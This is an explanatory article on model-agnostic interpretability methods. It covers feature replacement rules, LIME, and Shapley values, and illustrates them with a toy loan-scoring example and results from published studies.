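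On some problems the choice of model hardly matters. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues, 2026) compares ten models trained to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey of 442,067 respondents. The models started with an AUC of about 0.89. Removing two questionable features that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease (an earlier diagnosis of angina or coronary disease, and a chest scan) lowered every model's AUC by about 0.05. The EBM then scored 0.8430, CatBoost 0.8439, the foundation model TabICL 0.8440 and even ordinary logistic regression 0.8405. Removing the two features changed the AUC over ten times as much as the choice of model did.

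Rudin's claim therefore holds up fairly well against boosted trees, particularly for predicting categories, but it is weaker as a general rule about tables than it was in 2018, because the best foundation models now beat the EBM on most datasets. A lender can't infer from a leaderboard whether the gap between the two on its own data is 0.001 or 0.03. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, gradually moving to more complex ones, and measuring the gain at each step. Rudin has proposed a similar policy, under which organisations that introduce a black box would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

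Black-box explanations can also improve models that are interpretable by design. Jia and colleagues ran a black-box explanation method on TabPFN to find which features the model was combining, then added those combinations to an EBM as terms. The EBM predicted better with them than with combinations chosen by the standard procedure. The researchers wanted a method that needs no internal access so that it would also work on future foundation models.

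### Models that the user can't replace

Advice to choose a readable model helps only people who can choose the model. A refused applicant, a journalist or a regulator usually has to deal with the model the lender already uses, and may see only its outputs. Rudin counts a secret model as a black box even if its formula is simple, and suspects that COMPAS would be readable if its owner published it. She proposes a rule against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Until a government adopts such a rule, outsiders have to work with black-box access. This is a strong argument for model-agnostic methods, regardless of which kind of model is more accurate.

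Language models are a harder case. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, agrees with most of Rudin's criticism but notes that her advice assumed a free choice between an interpretable model and a black box, and that nobody can replace a large language model with a decision tree. Leonelli proposes having the language model read the documents and pass the facts to a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables and probabilities that experts specify in advance. The network would do the reasoning, so an applicant for welfare benefits, for example, could challenge a specific link in it. Leonelli acknowledges that translating text into variables is still an unsolved problem. That step remains a black box, and the network may reason correctly from wrong information if the language model misreads, say, the applicant's employment status.

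For images, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a picture with prototypes, which are parts of training images. To identify a sparrow, such a network might match the head and throat to those of known sparrows and add up the similarities. These networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from, and the matches are part of the actual calculation. A wolf detector of this kind might display a patch of snow as one of its prototypes, which would immediately reveal that it relies on snow. But the network also learns how to measure similarity, in layers that no one can interpret, so the viewer can see which patches matched but not why.

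### What internal access adds

A third option, besides explaining the model from the outside or replacing it, is to explain it using its internals. The clearest gain is speed. To estimate the slope of the score for each of d features from the outside, an analyst needs at least d + 1 queries, one for the original input and one for each changed feature. A colour photo of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so it needs at least 150,529 queries. With access to a neural network's gradients, the analyst can compute every slope in one backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few predictions. These slopes are also exact, apart from rounding, while a difference between two queries only approximates them.

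When a model is a weighted sum, anyone with access to its weights can calculate each feature's exact contribution without querying the model. The debt-only model is 0.1 + 0.2I + 0.6D, and the average applicant has I = D = 0.5 and a score of 0.5. Relative to that average, the explained applicant's high income contributes 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and low debt contributes 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. Together they account for the whole gap between the average score of 0.5 and this applicant's 0.9. *Methods Overview* notes that these contributions are the Shapley values, which model-agnostic methods usually have to estimate from many queries.

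P also doesn't appear in the formula, so the model doesn't use postcode for any possible applicant. Someone who can only query the model would have to try every possible input to be sure of this.

A model with visible parts is also easier to change. In the heart-attack study, the EBM caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's in one run. Bin Tareaf and colleagues edited the curves and surfaces that involved sex, adjusted the constant for each group, and cut the gap to about one percentage point. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked about as well, including for XGBoost, so closing the gap didn't require a readable model. But the readable model showed where the gap came from: sex affected the predictions partly through its interactions with age, general health and smoking.

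Heatmaps like those of the husky and the flute typically come from a network's internals, so access to internals doesn't guarantee understanding. But examining internals can answer questions that querying the model can't. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) argues that feature importance doesn't reveal the mechanism behind a prediction. The paper instead examines TabPFN's internals and finds interpretable structure in the values passed between layers.

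The main drawback of methods that work on any model is that they need many queries, which take longer when each prediction is slow. TabICL took 1,154 seconds to score 88,413 people in the heart-attack study, or about 77 a second, while the EBM took a tenth of a second for all of them. A method that needs 1,000 altered copies of each person would take 13 seconds per explanation with TabICL, and more than three and a half hours for 1,000 people. Jia and colleagues limited their explanation method to 500 samples and to combinations of at most three features for this reason. A shortcut designed for one type of model can avoid much of this computation, but the lender would need a different one each time it changed the type of model.

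## Changing a feature and choosing what replaces it

LIME, SHAP, anchors and counterfactual explanations all work by changing one or more features, querying the model again and recording how much the output changes. The result depends heavily on which replacement values the analyst chooses, and researchers disagree about what those should be.

### Changing one feature at a time

In the loan example, the explained applicant has I = D = P = 1 and a score of 0.9. Setting I to 0 lowers the score by 0.2 under all four models. Setting D to 0 lowers it by 0.6 under the debt-only and both-needed models and does not change it under the other two. Setting P to 0 lowers it by 0.6 under the postcode-only and both-needed models and does not change it under the other two. The changes to D and P produce the two invented applicants that distinguished the models earlier.

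A yes/no feature has only one alternative value, but a feature such as income has many, so the analyst can try a range of them and plot the predictions as a curve, known as a ceteris paribus plot (Latin for "other things equal"). *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, describes choosing evenly spaced values between the smallest and largest in the data, substituting each one in turn, querying the model, and marking the real value with a dot. In one example, a model estimates the probability that a penguin is female. For a male with a bill 20.6 millimetres deep, this probability rises slightly as the depth is reduced, then falls a lot. Someone who tried only a small reduction would wrongly expect larger ones to raise the probability too.

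*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot, which draws such a curve for every record in a dataset on the same axes. The older partial dependence plot shows only the average of these curves, which can hide interactions. In one of the paper's simulations, a feature raised the outcome for about half of the records and lowered it equally steeply for the rest, so the average curve was nearly flat, as if the feature had no effect.

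A model trained on 156 patients from a depression trial, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine, showed a similar pattern. Switching the treatment made no difference on average to the predicted severity of depression, but it changed the predictions for individual patients by up to 3 points in either direction on a standard scale, which is enough to matter clinically. The model generally predicted that married patients would do better with therapy and unmarried patients with the drug. To check that this interaction wasn't an accident of fitting, Goldstein and colleagues placed the real plot among 19 others made from simulated data without it. The real plot was easy to pick out, and a random guess would have been right only one time in 20.

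For images and text, changing a feature usually means hiding it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) lists several ways to hide part of an image, including setting its pixels to zero (black), painting it grey, blurring it, and having a generative model fill the gap with something plausible. Each has drawbacks. A black patch changes little if the hidden object was already black. Blurring leaves large, smooth shapes such as mountains visible. A generative model trained on photos in which every wolf stands on snow would probably fill a hidden background with more snow.

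With text, the analyst can simply delete a word. Deleting "not" from "This is not bad." leaves a natural sentence with the opposite meaning, but deleting "is" leaves one that hardly anyone would write, and the score may change only because the wording is unnatural.

### Changing several features together

Changing one feature at a time does not reveal how the either-enough model works. If the analyst sets only D or only P to 0, the other still adds the 0.6 and the score stays at 0.9. Anyone who tested only single features would conclude that neither debt nor postcode matters, although setting both to 0 lowers the score by 0.6, to 0.3. The both-needed model has the reverse problem, because changing either feature alone lowers the score by 0.6, the same amount as changing both.

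To be sure of catching every such combination, the analyst has to test every group of features. Each of the d features is either kept or replaced, which gives 2^d versions of the input, or 1,048,576 for 20 features. At TabICL's speed of 77 predictions a second in the heart-attack study, explaining the prediction for one person would take almost four hours. Methods that consider groups therefore usually test only a sample of them.

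Answering a narrow question takes far fewer queries. Two are enough to check whether setting D to 0 would change this applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) show in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that querying the model directly can outperform more elaborate attribution methods on questions this specific.

### Three rules for the replacement

Most models require a value for every feature, so the analyst can't simply leave one out of a loan application. Let S be the features that keep their values, R the features that the analyst replaces, and v(S) the resulting score. There are three usual rules for filling in R:

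- A fixed baseline takes the values from one chosen reference input x′, such as an all-zero record or a grey image: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_R).
- The marginal rule draws the values from real records, regardless of the features in S, and averages the scores: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. Many researchers call this rule interventional.
- The conditional rule draws the values only from cases that match the explained one on the features in S: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S].

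Here E stands for an average over the draws. The table shows how much the explained applicant's score falls under each rule.

| Replaced | Rule | Debt-only | Postcode-only | Both-needed | Either-enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Baseline of 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D | Marginal | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| D | Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | Baseline of 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| P | Marginal | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
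| P | Conditional | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D and P | Baseline of 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D and P | Marginal | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D and P | Conditional | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The marginal figures are half the baseline figures because half of the drawn values are 1, the applicant's original value. Under the conditional rule, replacing D alone has no effect under any model, because every real applicant with a favoured postcode also has low debt. The conditional rows are the same for all four models because this rule uses only inputs that occur among real applicants, and the models agree on all of those.

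The conditional rule can also credit a feature that the model doesn't use. Suppose someone knows nothing about an applicant and then learns that P = 1. The expected score under the debt-only model rises from 0.5 to 0.8, because a favoured postcode makes low debt more likely. The rule therefore credits postcode with 0.3. Under the marginal rule, the expected score stays at 0.5.

Small variations in a rule can change the result. The marginal rule defined above takes D and P from the same record when it replaces both, so they still match each other. Covert and colleagues describe another method, Quantitative Input Influence, that draws each feature separately. With separate draws, replacing the pair would lower the score by 0.45 under the both-needed model but by only 0.15 under the either-enough model.

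### Inputs that never occur

A fixed baseline and the marginal rule can both create an applicant with low debt and an unfavoured postcode, whom the lender has never encountered. Other datasets produce stranger combinations. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) mentions pregnant men, and *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) mentions retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. Checking pairs of features doesn't always reveal the problem. *Ceteris Paribus Plots* shows an altered penguin whose bill depth is plausible for its body mass and for its species, but not for both together.

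When changing a feature produces an input unlike the training data, the model still returns a score, but the training data did little to determine it. Goldstein and colleagues trained a random forest on data in which two features were never both positive. Where both were positive, its predictions continued to rise in roughly the same pattern as elsewhere. A different learning algorithm might have produced a different pattern there. The dot on each individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve marks the case's actual feature value, which helps a reader see how far a stretch of the curve is from real cases.

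Hooker and Mentch tested how much this can distort feature rankings. They generated data from a known formula with ten features, five of which had the same weight, and trained models on it. They measured each feature's importance by shuffling its values among the records and seeing how much the prediction error grew, which amounts to applying the marginal rule to a whole dataset. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct. When two of the five equally weighted features were strongly correlated, random forests and neural networks ranked those two above the other three, and often above a feature with a larger weight. Linear models still ranked all the features correctly.

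A simpler experiment shows why. The outcome depended only on x₁, but x₂ was strongly correlated with x₁. The forest learned roughly the right pattern among real cases. But there were no real cases where one feature was high and the other low, and there the forest's predictions also varied with x₂. Shuffling moved many of the test points into these empty regions, so it correctly showed that the forest's output depends on x₂ there. It would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ matters for the outcome, or for the cases the forest will normally see.

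Splicing together values from different records is especially harmful when a model is trained to detect unusual combinations. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, trained models to detect outliers in artificial data with 20 features. In each outlier, the first five features broke a correlation that held in the other 99% of cases, so a correct explanation would give those five the largest attributions. With the marginal rule, about a quarter of the explanations failed to do so at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. The conditional rule failed far less often. The models were perfectly accurate, but the splicing created new outliers for them to detect.

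Borgonovo and colleagues propose several ways to keep altered points near the data. One is to predict a feature from all the others and shuffle only the prediction errors. They convert each feature to a bell-shaped scale before shuffling and convert it back afterwards, so that the new values stay within the observed range. When two features had a correlation of 0.95, the altered points stayed among the real ones. Another approach moves a feature only between the ends of a narrow interval around its real value.

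The first approach measures what a feature adds beyond the others. In the loan data, postcode predicts debt perfectly, so no variation in debt would be left to shuffle. Debt would therefore get an importance of zero, even in the model that uses only debt.

### The model or the data

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is right in principle. They distinguish a person's actual characteristics from the values entered into the program. The entered values cause the output, regardless of how the actual characteristics affect one another. Typing in a different postcode doesn't change the debt field, so an analyst who wants to know what the postcode field does should leave the distribution of the other fields unchanged. The marginal formula gives exactly the average score after such an intervention.

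Janzing and colleagues' simplest example is close to the loan case. A model returns x₁, and x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Shapley values computed with the conditional rule give x₂ half of the credit, while those computed with the marginal rule give it none. The paper was partly a response to SHAP, which was defined with the conditional rule but whose software used the marginal one as an approximation. They thought the software was right to use the marginal rule, and wanted to stop others from switching it to the conditional one in an attempt to improve it.

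They also tested both rules on linear models, taking each feature's weight times its distance from the average as the correct attribution. The marginal rule came closer, but this is weak evidence because, for a linear model, the marginal rule gives that formula by definition.

Covert and colleagues favour the conditional rule because they treat f(x) as an estimate of the probability of an outcome given all the features, so v(S) should be the estimate given only the features in S. They prove that only the conditional average is consistent with both the laws of probability and the true distribution of the data. On this view, the marginal rule is an approximation that is exact when the features are independent. Replacing features with their averages is exact when the features are independent and the model is also linear.

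Frye and colleagues also argue that the marginal rule can hide a bias that a model still has in practice. They trained a neural network to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new version made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. The marginal rule gave sex an importance of zero in the new version, whereas the conditional rule gave similar explanations for both versions.

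That is a reasonable worry for a regulator who cares about how the model treats current applicants. But the conditional rule can't show whether a model uses sex itself or features correlated with it. The lender needs to make the same distinction between debt and postcode. The four loan models get different explanations only if the rule tries combinations of features that no real applicant has.

The choice therefore depends on the question, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They illustrate this with two experiments that use Shapley values. In the first, they trained a linear model of default risk on data from the peer-to-peer lender LendingClub, ranked each applicant's features, and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the marginal rule.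 That result was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model the marginal rule measures exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average. Still, this is the right effect to measure if an applicant wants to know which entries lowered the score.

In the second experiment, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Their model tended to use one gene from each correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional rule shared the credit within each group and so recovered more of the 40 genes. A biologist looking for genes to study cares little about which ones a particular model used. Chen and colleagues nevertheless think that being true to the model is best for most uses of explainable AI, because the aim is usually to explain the model.

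Both rules ignore the possibility that changing one feature in the world will change another. If paying off debts helped people move to the favoured area, lower debt would eventually raise an applicant's score even under the postcode-only model. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a method that includes such indirect effects and reports them separately from direct ones. The method requires knowing which features influence which others, and querying the model can't provide that information.

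The conditional rule can also be hard to apply. The simplest way is to average over real records that share the kept values, but with many features, or continuous ones, there may be no such records. The analyst then has to train a second model to generate suitable values, and errors in that model affect the explanation. This may be one reason the marginal rule remains the default in SHAP's software.

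### The same operation in different methods

Covert and colleagues found that 26 explanation methods can be described by three choices: how the method removes features, which output it records, and how it summarises the results. The table shows these choices for six of the methods.

| Method | Replacement | What it records | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | Zeros | The prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
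| PredDiff | Conditional, approximated | The prediction | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| Permutation test | Marginal | Error over a dataset | Effect of removing each feature alone |
| RISE | Zeros | The prediction | Average score when the feature is kept |
| LIME for images | Default values, such as grey | The prediction | Weights of a fitted additive model |
| KernelSHAP | Marginal | The prediction | Shapley values |

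Occlusion and PredDiff, for example, differ only in what they substitute for the removed feature. The three choices are independent of each other, and Covert and colleagues created more than 60 new methods by recombining them. Because two methods can differ in more than one choice, their disagreements are hard to interpret. If occlusion and KernelSHAP highlight different parts of a photo, the cause could be the replacement values or the way of summarising. An analyst can find out which by running both with the same replacement rule.

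## Fitting a simple model around one prediction: LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) switches off random groups of features, records the model's output each time, and uses regression to estimate how much each feature mattered. The regression produces a simple model, called a surrogate, whose coefficients are the explanation.

### The algorithm

LIME first splits the input into parts that a person can understand. Ribeiro and colleagues use words for text and superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) for images. For tables, the parts are usually ranges of values, such as "income in the top quarter". LIME codes each part as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is switched off, so the input being explained becomes a row of ones.

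Molnar's chapter *LIME* works through the remaining steps for a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree rated as spam with a probability of 0.99. LIME deletes words at random and runs the tree on each shortened comment. Among the five variants in the chapter, the spam probability was 0.17 whenever "channel!" was missing and 0.99 whenever it was present. LIME also weights each variant by its closeness to the original, measured here as the share of words kept, so a variant with six of the seven words had a weight of 0.86 and one with four had 0.57. A weighted regression then gave "channel!" a large positive coefficient and the other words listed in the chapter coefficients of zero.

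All the listed coefficients were zero for the harmless comment "PSY is a good guy" because no deletion changed the predicted class. LIME can only measure the effect of removing features that are present, so it explains little when a prediction depends on the absence of something.

Formally, LIME looks for the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))².

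- f is the model, and x is the explained input.
- g is a candidate surrogate, normally a weighted sum of the readable parts.
- z is a changed version of x, and z′ is the same version written as ones and zeros.
- π_x(z) is the weight for closeness. The usual choice is exp(−dist(x, z)²/σ²), where dist is a distance and σ, the kernel width, sets the size of the neighbourhood.
- L is the local misfit, which adds up the surrogate's squared errors and counts close variants more.
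- Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For weighted sums, Ribeiro and colleagues make it infinite if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise.

Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so LIME selects K parts with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero. It then fits the coefficients of those parts by weighted least squares.

The user can check the coefficients by changing the input and running the model again. In the 2016 blog post *LIME*, a classifier gave a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" had coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both words should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the classifier's new output was close to that.

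Most of the running time is spent querying the model. On a laptop in 2016, an explanation with 5,000 variants took about three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

### The width of the neighbourhood

The loan example has only three features, so LIME can use all eight combinations instead of a random sample. Suppose switching a feature off sets it to 0, and the squared distance is the number of features switched off. A variant with one feature off then has weight e^(−1/σ²), a variant with two off has the square of that weight, and the variant with all three off has its cube.

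With these weights, the coefficient on D is the weighted average effect of low debt on the score. In the both-needed model, low debt adds 0.6 when P is on and nothing when P is off, so the coefficient is 0.6 times the share of the total weight that falls on variants with P on. That share is 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). In the either-enough model, low debt adds 0.6 only when P is off, so the coefficient is 0.6 times the remaining share.

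| Kernel width σ | Share of weight with P on | Coefficient on D, both-needed | Coefficient on D, either-enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (equal weights) | 50% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1.3 | 64% | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 0.75 | 86% | 0.51 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0.60 | 0 |

In these two models, P always gets the same coefficient as D, and income gets 0.2 at every width. With equal weights, the lender therefore sees identical explanations for two models that treat debt and postcode in opposite ways. With a very narrow neighbourhood, LIME reduces to changing one feature at a time, and the either-enough model appears to use neither debt nor postcode. The debt-only model is a weighted sum, so D gets 0.6 and P gets 0 at every width.

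Both extremes are valid. The narrow fit shows the effect of a single change to this application, and the wide fit shows the average effect of a feature across many altered applications. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore describes locality as a modelling assumption about which changed inputs should represent nearby cases. With one particular choice of weights, the coefficients equal Shapley values.

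Most users keep the default width, which LIME's Python software sets for tables at 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, or 1.3 for three columns. Molnar knows of no good reason for the 0.75 and gives an example in which a single feature's effect appears negative, positive or absent depending on the width. He advises trying several widths and checking whether the explanations make sense. *Green LIME* (2025) points out that a very uneven model needs a small width, but that users often don't know how uneven their model is.

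Amoukou and Brunel (2026), in *Regional Explanations*, measured the effect by explaining a random forest's predictions on a German credit dataset with 1,000 records and 20 features. Halving the width reversed the sign of 20% of the coefficients, so those features appeared to help an applicant in one explanation and hurt the same applicant in the other.

### Recovering known features

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models whose important features they already knew. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees to classify reviews of books and DVDs, limiting each model to at most ten words for any one review. LIME explained every prediction on the test set using 15,000 variants of each review, and could name up to ten words per explanation. On average, it found more than 90% of the words the model had used.

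A simpler method that removed words one at a time, in order of their effect, did much worse on the decision trees. Removing a single word often changed nothing, just as removing only debt or only postcode changes nothing in the either-enough model. This is good evidence for switching off several features together.

It is much weaker evidence about complex models, because the test suited LIME in several ways. The readable parts were the same words the models used, so no information was lost in converting between them. The limit of ten words matched the true number, and a weighted sum has nearly the right form for a logistic regression. The test also checked only whether LIME named the right words, not the size or sign of their coefficients. On the both-needed and either-enough models with equal weights, LIME would give the same explanation for both models but still get a perfect score for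 naming all three features.

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows mathematically that LIME's explanations are meaningful for linear models and simple decision trees, and leaves more complex models to future work. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) studied the version of LIME for tables, which divides each column's values into quarters and records only whether a new value falls in the same quarter as the original. They proved that if the model is linear, LIME's coefficients are on average proportional to the model's slopes, and features the model doesn't use get zero.

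But the constant of proportionality differs between features. Garreau and von Luxburg explained the function 10x₁ − 10x₂, which is equally steep in both features, and got average coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. When they reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, the second coefficient vanished but the first did not. Each coefficient is the slope times the difference between the feature's average value inside the quarter and its average outside. At certain widths these averages are equal, so the coefficient is zero and LIME drops a feature that matters. More samples don't help, because the estimates converge to zero.

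A follow-up, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020), found that LIME can also give misleading explanations for models that divide the input space into boxes and predict a constant value in each, as decision trees do.

Amoukou and Brunel ran a similar recall test on functions that change from one region to another. The simplest outputs x₁ + x₂ when x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ when x₆ is positive. All the features are independent, so correlations can't explain any errors. They left x₆ out of the scoring and checked whether the two features with the largest attributions were the two in use for that case. LIME found 53% of the features in use, compared with 40% for picking two of the five remaining features at random. On two more complicated functions, it found 43% and 44%.

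LIME ran with its default settings, which make the neighbourhood wide enough to include many points on the other side of the switch at x₆ = 0. At those points x₃ and x₄ affect the output, so their coefficients are correct for the neighbourhood but not for the case being explained.

Amoukou and Brunel's own method, R-LOCO, avoids this by looking for the regions first. For each record, it measures how much worse a model's prediction becomes without each feature. It then groups records with similar patterns of losses and explains each record by its group's averages. R-LOCO found 97%, 86% and 67% of the features on the three functions, but these functions suit a method that looks for regions. Because it averages over a group, R-LOCO can miss what is unusual about one applicant. It also fails if two regions differ only in the direction of an effect, unless the grouping takes signs into account.

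### Choosing which cases to explain

One explanation reveals little about a model as a whole, and people don't have time to read thousands of them. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure called submodular pick, which chooses a small, varied set of cases for a person to inspect.

LIME explains every case in a collection. Each feature j then gets an overall importance Iⱼ, the square root of the sum of its absolute coefficients across all the explanations. A set of cases covers a feature if at least one of its explanations uses that feature, and the set's value is the total importance of the features it covers. If two applicants' explanations both use income and debt, adding the second applicant to the first doesn't raise the set's value, so the procedure would instead pick someone whose explanation uses postcode.

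Finding the best set is computationally hard, so the procedure adds one case at a time, choosing whichever increases the total most. This guarantees a total of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value.

In an experiment with 100 people per condition, Ribeiro and colleagues asked users to choose between the original newsgroup classifier and the cleaned version, which generalised better. Users saw explanations of six posts, with six words in each. They chose correctly more often when the posts were selected by submodular pick than at random. In another experiment, users marked words for deletion from the original classifier over three rounds. Those who saw posts selected by submodular pick removed 200 words on average, while those who saw random posts removed 157. The submodular pick group's classifiers also did better on web pages.

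Submodular pick favours features that matter in many cases. A feature that affects only a few applicants adds little to the total, so the procedure may leave those applicants out when the set is small, even if they are the ones the model treats badly. Submodular pick also relies on LIME's coefficients, so it inherits their errors.

### Different answers from run to run

Because LIME samples at random, running it twice on the same prediction can give different explanations. *Green LIME* describes this as the most frequent criticism of the method.

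*ITL-LIME* (2025) measures the overlap between repeated explanations as the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in any of them. In two of its settings, standard LIME scored 0.79 and 0.87. For images, *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compares ten runs on each of 100 photos. The average agreement between rankings of the top ten patches was 0.889, where 1 means identical rankings.

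The instability gets worse with more features and narrower neighbourhoods. Suppose LIME switches off each of 20 features with probability one half. A typical variant has ten features off, and with σ = 1 its weight is e^(−10), or about 0.000045. Only 21 of the 1,048,576 possible variants have at most one feature off, so a run of 5,000 samples has about a 10% chance of including any of them. The few fairly close variants in the sample dominate the fit, and the next run will draw different ones.

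*GLIME* (2023) gives a number of samples sufficient to guarantee a stable answer under this kind of sampling. Each extra feature multiplies that number by more than 16, and halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies it by about 160,000. Far fewer samples may be enough in practice, since the guarantee covers the worst case. Still, this growth shows why a user can't simply choose a very narrow neighbourhood to make the explanation local. GLIME instead draws its samples from close to the explained case, so that few are wasted.

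Another remedy is to remove the randomness. *ITL-LIME* replaces the random variants with real records from the neighbourhood and from a related dataset, and its repeated explanations agreed completely. D-LIME, an older variant that also uses real records, did equally well on this measure but imitated the model less closely. Any procedure without random steps can easily produce perfect agreement, so agreement does not show whether the explanation is right.

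### Samples that could not exist

For tables, LIME's standard sampling draws new values for each column separately, from a bell curve with that column's mean and spread. It can therefore produce unrealistic inputs, as the marginal rule for replacing features does.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, measured how often random changes of this kind produce impossible records. Adding bell-curve noise to five columns of US census data gave 73% of the altered records at least one impossible value, such as a negative capital gain or a week of more than 168 working hours. The figure stayed at 73% when the noise preserved the correlations between columns. Most people have no capital gains or losses, so symmetrical noise makes each of these two columns negative about half the time, which alone would make about three-quarters of the records impossible.

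For text, *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model write fluent variations of a sentence instead of deleting words. This makes the samples more natural, but the explanation also depends on what the language model writes. More realistic samples don't necessarily make LIME more stable. When *Inpainting Insights* filled the hidden patches of photos with realistic content instead of a plain colour, agreement between runs fell slightly, from 0.889 to 0.852.

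### A better fit near the explained case

A surrogate can match the model well on average and still be wrong about the case it is supposed to explain. Burger trained a neural network on two interlocking crescents of points and fitted simple surrogates around 50 places on the boundary between them. The average squared difference between the surrogate's probability and the network's was 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood, but 0.109 within a small circle around the explained point. Only about 4% of the samples fell inside that circle, so they had little influence on the fit.

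Molnar lists the measure of fit as one of LIME's strengths because it gives users an idea of how far to trust an explanation. Two 2026 studies suggest that it is a poor warning that an explanation may be unreliable. Burger found that changing the sampling procedure altered the coefficients without a comparable change in how well the surrogate matched the model. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), dividing a numerical feature into ranges changed LIME's attributions, while R², a standard measure of fit, stayed almost constant.

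To improve the fit, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) introduced HF-LIME in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*. It samples directly from a ball around the explained case and fits a surrogate that can bend, made of several straight pieces. Across five datasets and a range of widths, its typical error was 65% lower than LIME's. An older method with the same sampling but a straight surrogate cut the error by 47%, so better sampling accounts for most of the gain. The test points came from the same kind of ball, which probably favoured both methods over LIME. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) also replaces the weighted sum, with a tree that a neural network can learn. Surrogates of this kind can represent interactions, but they give the user more to read than one number per feature.

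*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) keeps the short weighted sum but requires it to match the model's output exactly at the explained case, which LIME does not. With equal weights, LIME's surrogate for the both-needed model gives the loan applicant a score of 0.75, and its surrogate for the either-enough model gives 1.05, although both models give 0.9. Koriche and colleagues also measured how well the model's output stays the same among inputs that the surrogate scores the same as the explained case. Their explanations consistently did better than LIME's on this measure.

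Adding their requirement to the equally weighted loan fit changes the coefficient on D from 0.3 for each model to 0.375 for the both-needed model and 0.225 for the either-enough model. The coefficient on income also changes, to 0.275 and 0.125 respectively, even though income adds 0.2 to every score in both models. A weighted sum has no term for the interaction between debt and postcode, so forcing it to be right in one place introduces errors elsewhere.

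It is hard to say which repair is best. Knab, Marton and colleagues (2025), in *Which LIME should I trust?*, surveyed nearly 50 variants and found no public code for half of them. Many papers compared a new variant only with the original LIME, and some used measures that were likely to confirm the claimed improvement.

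## Dividing a prediction among features: Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values always divide the whole difference between a prediction and its baseline among the model's features. LIME's coefficients don't have to add up to the prediction, and they depend on how wide a neighbourhood the user chooses, a setting that Shapley values don't have. SHAP is a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values.

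### Features joining in every order

The both-needed model gives a baseline of all zeros a score of 0.1. Switching the baseline's features to the applicant's values one at a time raises the score to 0.9. The changes in score always add up to 0.8, but how much a feature adds can depend on when it is switched. Whichever of debt and postcode is switched first adds nothing, and the other adds 0.6.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed dividing a team's winnings by giving each player the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order of joining. Three features can join in six orders. Income adds 0.2 in all six, and the other two features add the following amounts.

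| Order | D adds, both-needed | P adds, both-needed | D adds, either-enough | P adds, either-enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, D, P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D, I, P | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| D, P, I | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| I, P, D | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| P, I, D | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| P, D, I | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

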